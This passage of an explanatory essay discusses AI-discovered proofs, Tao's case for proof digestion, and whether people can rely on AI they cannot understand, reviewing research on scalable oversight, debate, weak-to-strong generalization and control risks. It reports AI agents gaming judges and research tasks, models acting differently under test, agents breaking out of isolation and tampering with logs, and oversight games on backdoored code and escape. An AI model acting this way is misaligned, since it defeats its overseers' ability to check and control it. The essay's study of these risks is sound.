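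Proving a result again takes more understanding than running a checker, because someone has to reconstruct the argument. In November, OpenAI added a proof that no method can have a smaller exponent. This lower bound may be harder to understand than a new method, which people can follow and test on examples, because it is a claim about every possible method, including ones nobody has written.

A third result concerns minimum spanning trees. If you know the price of every possible cable link between a set of towns, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. One easy way to find it is to sort the links by price and, starting with the cheapest, add each one unless it would close a loop. But sorting a million links can take around 20 million comparisons. Computer scientists wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links. In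 the 1990s they found one that achieved this on average by making random choices, but they still had no method that achieved it without them.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method on 23 November 2026. They credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Scott Aaronson reports in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument. Simplifying an argument usually requires knowing which parts are essential, so the three researchers evidently understood this one well enough to rewrite it, even though they had not thought of it.

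All these systems found something that specialists had missed for decades, but some of the results took people far more effort to understand than others. How far a machine outperforms people is therefore a poor guide to how hard its discoveries are to follow. The length of the argument, the number of fields it uses and how carefully someone writes it up seem to matter more.

### Tao's case for proof digestion

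The mathematician Terence Tao made the case for this kind of work three months before the Riemann proof appeared. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, imagines asking what mathematicians want from solving problems. "As many solutions as possible" won't do, because many supposed solutions are wrong. Adding a demand for verification leaves the possibility of a correct proof that nobody understands. By repeatedly repairing the goal, he ends up with five stages:

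1. Somebody or something generates a proof.
2. People or computers verify it.
3. Somebody explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result enters the standard theory of its field, with its best proof in place of its first one.

Tao calls the last stage canonicalization and considers it the most valuable. Many applications become possible only after it, and AI systems learn from the textbooks it produces.

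In the past, mathematicians could focus mainly on the first stage, because a person who struggled for years to find a proof nearly always ended up understanding it. They also trained students and developed techniques along the way. The number of solved problems was therefore a good sign of overall progress. Tao expects AI to break this connection, because a machine can supply a proof without producing the understanding, trained students or new techniques. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

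Tao also expects proofs to arrive faster than people can deal with them. For seven of the ten unpublished research problems in one independent test, at least one of four AI systems gave an acceptable solution, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. An expert may need days to referee a single proof, and journals rely on volunteers. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining and refereeing. *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, a guest post on Tao's blog by Sanderson (2026), similarly proposes giving "motivated explanations" as much academic credit as new proofs have traditionally earned.

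AI could write the explanations too, but Tao thinks its record is mixed. AI systems often spend pages on trivial steps and rush through the new idea. More polish might make the explanations worse. Human authors tend to leave traces when they find a step hard, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which show the reader where to slow down. In a perfectly smooth text, the hard steps look like the easy ones. McBurnett is more hopeful, since AI drafted much of the work that followed the Riemann proof, but none of those accounts is complete yet, so they don't settle the disagreement.

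As a rule of thumb, Tao thinks authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. Alpöge's proof did not meet that standard when it came out. The rule makes sense for journals, whose readers want to learn something. But if it had applied to every release, outsiders could not have started shortening and explaining the proof until Alpöge had mastered it himself.

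### How far games and proofs resemble other work

People had advantages in these cases that they might not have with a more general superintelligence. One is that the rules of Go and logic stay the same while people study them. A Go player can try an opening from 2017 today and learn whether it still works. But a government trying to learn from how a machine handled a trade negotiation would never face the same negotiation twice, and the other side would have learned from the first one.

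People could also check the results. A grandmaster who misunderstands one of AlphaZero's plans will lose games with it, and a mathematician who misreads a step can check the step against the Lean code. But if a machine recommended a reform of primary schools, a minister who misunderstood the reasons might not find out for ten years, and even then other changes could explain what happened in the schools.

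No one in the chess experiment was trying to mislead the grandmasters. AlphaZero chose its moves to win games, and the researchers chose which of its positions to show. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the grandmasters would have noticed examples chosen to mislead them. A general system might choose its own examples to show people who are deciding whether to trust it or switch it off.

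General systems may be easier to learn from in one respect, because people can ask them questions. AlphaZero couldn't answer questions, so Schut and colleagues had to extract its concepts from the network. A mathematician who gets stuck on the Riemann proof can ask Claude why a step is there, ask for a simpler case, and check the reply against the code. How much this helps outside mathematics depends on whether the answers are honest and whether people have a way to check them.

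The learners were also exceptional people with plenty of time. Professional Go players spent years studying programs that all played the same game. A superintelligence working in hundreds of fields could make discoveries much faster than specialists could study them. If people could absorb 100 major results a year and machines produced 1,000, at least 90% would go unexplained, even if people were capable of understanding each one.

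## Whether people can rely on what they cannot understand

Mathematicians can safely rely on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026, even though hardly anyone can follow it, because computers have checked every step. People are starting to rely on AI for work that nothing can check as thoroughly, and some researchers think this could end in catastrophe.

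### From poor understanding to catastrophe

The argument has four premises:

1. People can't confirm what an AI system is aiming at.
2. They can't reliably judge the quality of its work.
3. If the system has bad aims or makes serious errors, nobody notices in time.
4. The system is so capable that nobody can undo the damage.

It is hard to confirm a system's aims when its workings are opaque, as they already are in current models. Companies can test how a model behaves, but UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

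People struggle to judge a system's work when the system is better than they are at the task or produces more than they can read. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. A system could write such code without being superintelligent.

Whether anyone notices a problem also depends on how much they check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Suppose a company makes 1,000 software changes a week that need careful review, and its staff review 800 of them. If AI triples the number of these changes but only doubles the number staff can review, they will review 1,600 of 3,000, and the gap will grow from 200 to 1,400. Chan and colleagues add that as AI takes over research,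 people may lose both the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to recognise them.

The argument's claim about irreversible damage depends on AI being close to superintelligent, or at least very powerful. A bank that discovers its lending network has been refusing good applicants can switch the network off and lend to them after all. Chan and colleagues describe a more worrying case from 2026, in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They were far from superintelligent, and people discovered what they had done. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable agents could keep running on computers outside their company's control,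 where they would be hard to contain.

If a single loss of control would be permanent, small risks add up. Suppose each new generation of AI has the same chance p of escaping control. The chance that people are still in control after n generations is then (1 − p)^n, a formula from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). If p is 5%, that chance is about 60% after ten generations and less than half after fourteen. Better oversight would lower p over time, so this is an illustration, not a forecast.

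The four premises imply only that nobody would know if a system's aims were bad. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adds that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals and that they would very likely be the wrong ones. MIRI therefore expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods. The claims about goals need separate evidence, because poor understanding of a system makes bad aims harder to find and correct but isn't evidence that the system has them.

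### When checking is easier than producing

The main reply is that people don't need to understand how a system found an answer if they can check the answer. People can easily confirm the factors of 8,633 by multiplying them, even if the factors came from an untrustworthy source. A program that checks formal proofs gives the same result whoever wrote the proof, so in cases like these the system's aims hardly matter.

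Park wants to extend this protection. When an AI system's reasoning has serious consequences, Park would require the system to state, in a form that a machine can check, the claims that the decision depends on. Park concedes that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer the wrong question. A program might prove that a bridge will carry 40-tonne lorries if the steel has a certain strength. The proof wouldn't show that the supplier had delivered that steel, or that nobody would drive a 60-tonne lorry across.

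Most advice can't be put into this form, and even experts may be unable to judge it by reading it. Companies often test a change to a website by showing the old version to half the visitors and the new version to the other half. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen people with at least two years' experience of running such tests predicted the results of 50 real ones and were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50, and even their most confident predictions were right only 49.3% of the time.

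The company can still find out which version is better by running the test. Trying something out is a good substitute for understanding it when the trial is quick, cheap and harmless. A plan for a new drug meets these conditions only in part. Chemists can quickly test in a dish whether a molecule sticks to its target, but learning whether it is safe to take for ten years takes about ten years. A government that adopts an AI's pension plan can't rerun the same years without it to compare the results. A laboratory that follows an AI's advice to spend five years on one approach won't learn what the approaches it rejected would have produced.

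Even easy checks have to be done properly. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them whenever another model judged their answers correct. The judges had no reference answers and had to give a yes-or-no verdict without writing out any working. One judge accepted a solution that was right until its last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

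The table shows what happened to one of the models under four different judges, over 150 rounds of training.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

With the weakest judge, the model's answers ended up almost always wrong, yet the judge always approved them. When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy stayed roughly level, so the judging caused the collapse. These models are tiny and provide little direct evidence about superintelligence. But the cause of the failure is general, because training that rewards a judge's approval produces whatever the judge approves, whether or not it is correct.

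### Scoring ability above human level

Genewein and colleagues call a broader version of this difficulty the evaluation problem. To keep improving a system and to know what it can do, developers need scores that they can get quickly, that cover general ability and that still work when the system is better than any person. Tests written by people soon become too easy. Comparing a machine's work with the best human work stops being useful once the machine does better, and experts can't mark millions of answers by hand. A system under strong pressure to score well may also find bugs that the test's designers never imagined.

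One option Genewein and colleagues discuss is to automate the tests, for example by having AI systems compete with one another or set one another problems. A person can see which of two chess programs won without being a better player than either. Another automatic test is to see how far a system can compress a large body of data. The score is the length of the compressed file, which can keep improving past human level. But each test measures one thing, and nobody knows how to choose a manageable set that together measures general ability.

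The other way is to set an open-ended goal, such as scientific progress, that a system could reach only with broad ability. But discoveries are rare, so scores would arrive slowly and depend heavily on luck.

A correct result may also be weak evidence of the ability a test was meant to measure. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a problem meant to test mathematical analysis that a model can instead solve by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that could contain the answer. Every step is right, so a judge looking for mistakes finds none. AI judges that looked for such shortcuts still missed some, mainly on problems beyond their own ability.

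The evaluation problem partly undermines the argument for catastrophe. If nobody can score a kind of work, training by reward can't easily make a machine much better at it. Genewein and colleagues list this problem among the things that could slow AI down. But this is only partly reassuring, because some dangerous skills are easy to score. A program can check whether an agent broke into a computer much more easily than it can check whether the agent's advice on pensions was honest.

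### Weaker judges and stronger systems

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Researchers can study it now by having a weak AI model, or a person without the relevant expertise, supervise a stronger model on questions whose answers only the researchers know.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced one such experiment in 2023, called weak-to-strong generalization. A strong model trains on a weak model's answers, including its mistakes. In the worst case, the strong model learns to make the same mistakes. But it may already have learned how to do the task in earlier training, in which case the weak model's answers only need to show it what people want. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes this as drawing out latent knowledge rather than teaching new abilities.

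The usual score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model's result − weak teacher's result) / (best possible result − weak teacher's result)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model could get 80% with perfect teaching but gets 75%, the model has closed 15 points of a 20-point gap, so the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

Anthropic used this task to see whether AI could do research on overseeing AI. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which it had not been designed for. But the method showed no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's full training system.

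The Claude agents could send each idea to a server that compared the results with the right answers. People would not have those answers when supervising a system with more knowledge than any human. Human mistakes might also be harder for a strong model to overcome than a weak model's mistakes. If people consistently prefer flattering answers, a strong model could learn that they want flattery instead of treating the preference as a mistake.

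In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a different method, debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything.

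The largest recent test on people is cautiously encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied 507 human judgments on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser, who sometimes argued for the true statement and sometimes for the false one, made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Groups of judges with weighted votes did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

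An accuracy of 57.6% is much better than where these people started, but it is still a poor basis for an important decision, because a coin toss would be right half the time. When AI models were the judges, debate improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem and a critic says whether it is right. In three out of five pairings of models, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with a critic. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken.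 A superintelligent critic would surely know more than its human judge, so its usefulness would depend mainly on whether the judge could check its objections.

Debate can also be part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the model learned to exploit the judge's errors. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. At first the critic also learned to exploit the judge, winning nearly every debate by writing very long critiques. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer, but the limit also kept honest critics from explaining complicated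 points.

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to outwit its overseer:

- In Mafia, a group has to work out which player is secretly killing the others.
- In debate, a judge has to choose the right answer.
- In Backdoor Code, an inspector has to spot a hidden flaw in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor has to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story.

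"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" measures general ability by chatbots' Elo ratings and estimates how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of its overseer, a gap at which users prefer the stronger system's answers about ten to one. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every step has to succeed.

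The estimated chances of successful oversight were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 9.4% for Wargames and 51.7% for debate. A judge who guesses in debate is right 50% of the time, so the higher figure doesn't show that oversight worked better there. In every game, oversight became less likely to succeed as the gap widened.

The games are simple, and the models were told to play the villain, so these figures don't give the odds of successfully supervising a real superintelligence. The differences between games may be more informative. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters didn't win more often. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger models wrote flaws that worked, not because they hid them better. Wang found that the judge's ability predicted how badly a model could fool it, but couldn't show that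 the gap between their abilities made a difference. Improving the judge may therefore help even when the system it supervises remains more capable.

### Aircraft, medicines and experts

People already rely on many things they don't understand. Most passengers couldn't explain how a jet engine works, but they are right to board the plane.

Aircraft engineers do understand jet engines, though, and investigators can usually trace a crash to its cause. Park makes a similar point about automated water treatment plants, which still employ people who know water chemistry because every complicated system eventually fails in a way its designers didn't foresee. Nobody understands a large language model that well, including its makers. Aircraft also have a measured safety record. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft, and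 a rate of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors. No one can currently give a comparable figure for the risk of losing control of a superintelligence.

Medicines are a better comparison, because doctors sometimes prescribe drugs when nobody knows how they work. They used aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. Randomised trials can show that a drug works even if its mechanism is unknown.

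But an AI model, unlike an aspirin tablet, may behave better when it recognises a test. Doctors also learn from a trial how one fixed drug affects patients like those who took part, whereas AI companies keep changing their models and users keep giving them new kinds of work. Trials of AI are still worth running, especially for narrow tasks that don't change much, but good results are weaker evidence about what a model will do with more power or in an unfamiliar situation.

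People also trust human experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, but other surgeons can, and a bad surgeon may lose their licence. If a system were better than every human expert, its only competent reviewers would be other AI systems.

### AI that explains AI

AI might explain what people cannot understand on their own. It already helps researchers describe neurons and explain proofs. Anthropic concludes that automated research is practical wherever a program can grade the results, and that the bottleneck is now designing good tests.

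People would still have to trust the AI that did the explaining. In Anthropic's experiment, one agent found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer, which defeated the purpose of the research. Another agent was supposed to predict whether pieces of code worked, but it ran them and read off the results. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but warns that AI research could eventually become "alien science", with ideas and results that people can't verify.

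People can test an explanation without trusting its source, so this problem isn't always circular. If an AI says that one group of neurons makes a model refuse loans to people with missed payments, engineers can switch those neurons off and see whether it still refuses them. This treats the explanation as a claim to check, as the successful judges did in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Such tests work less well for behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, because someone has to think of those circumstances first.

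AI systems could also watch one another. In the simulated mathematics conference where agents exploited a faulty proof checker, some agents objected but could not stop the others. According to Genewein and colleagues, the researchers who ran the simulation thought the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or alert the experimenters. The watchers would still have to resist persuasion and not join in the cheating. Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

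UK AISI interviewed 25 experts and found that existing oversight methods largely work for today's systems. But these methods rely on features that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text, a limited ability to cheat on tests, and internal workings that people can partly interpret. UK AISI identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and judged that newer methods aren't yet mature enough to make up for these possible losses. The experts disagreed about some of the most important questions, including whether companies will adopt designs that reason without text, and whether monitoring and blocking a system's actions would be enough to prevent harm.

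### Institutions that manage without understanding

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology". In Genewein and colleagues' summary, even human-level AI could have effects that are profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and that arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt without great disruption. On this view, institutions can manage powerful systems without understanding them.

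Institutions routinely rely on things they do not fully understand. Finance ministers manage economies without understanding everything that happens in them, and insurers price fire cover without knowing how each building will burn. Courts can make a company pay for the harm its product caused, even if nobody can explain exactly how the product failed. These methods depend on seeing results and responding to them, so they work best when the damage is limited and there is time to learn from it.

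Chan and colleagues give the strongest reason to doubt that this would be enough for superintelligence. They argue that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly outthink and outperform the others. A regulator can fine a bank because the bank can't outmanoeuvre the whole legal system. An AI much more capable than the regulator might hide its failures, persuade officials to ignore them or act before anyone could respond.

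This reply depends on AI quickly becoming far more capable than the people around it, which is largely what the "normal technology" view denies. Chan and colleagues allow that AI might surpass people in a few fields long before it does so generally, and that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow its effects. In that case, institutions would have time to learn from smaller failures. But people who can oversee AI may still not do so. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that companies may skip oversight to save money or time, or through negligence.

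Some precautions would help even if nobody could explain a model's decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent inspectors inside AI companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants, and preparing ways to pause particular research projects at data centres. They want governments to set these up in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking.
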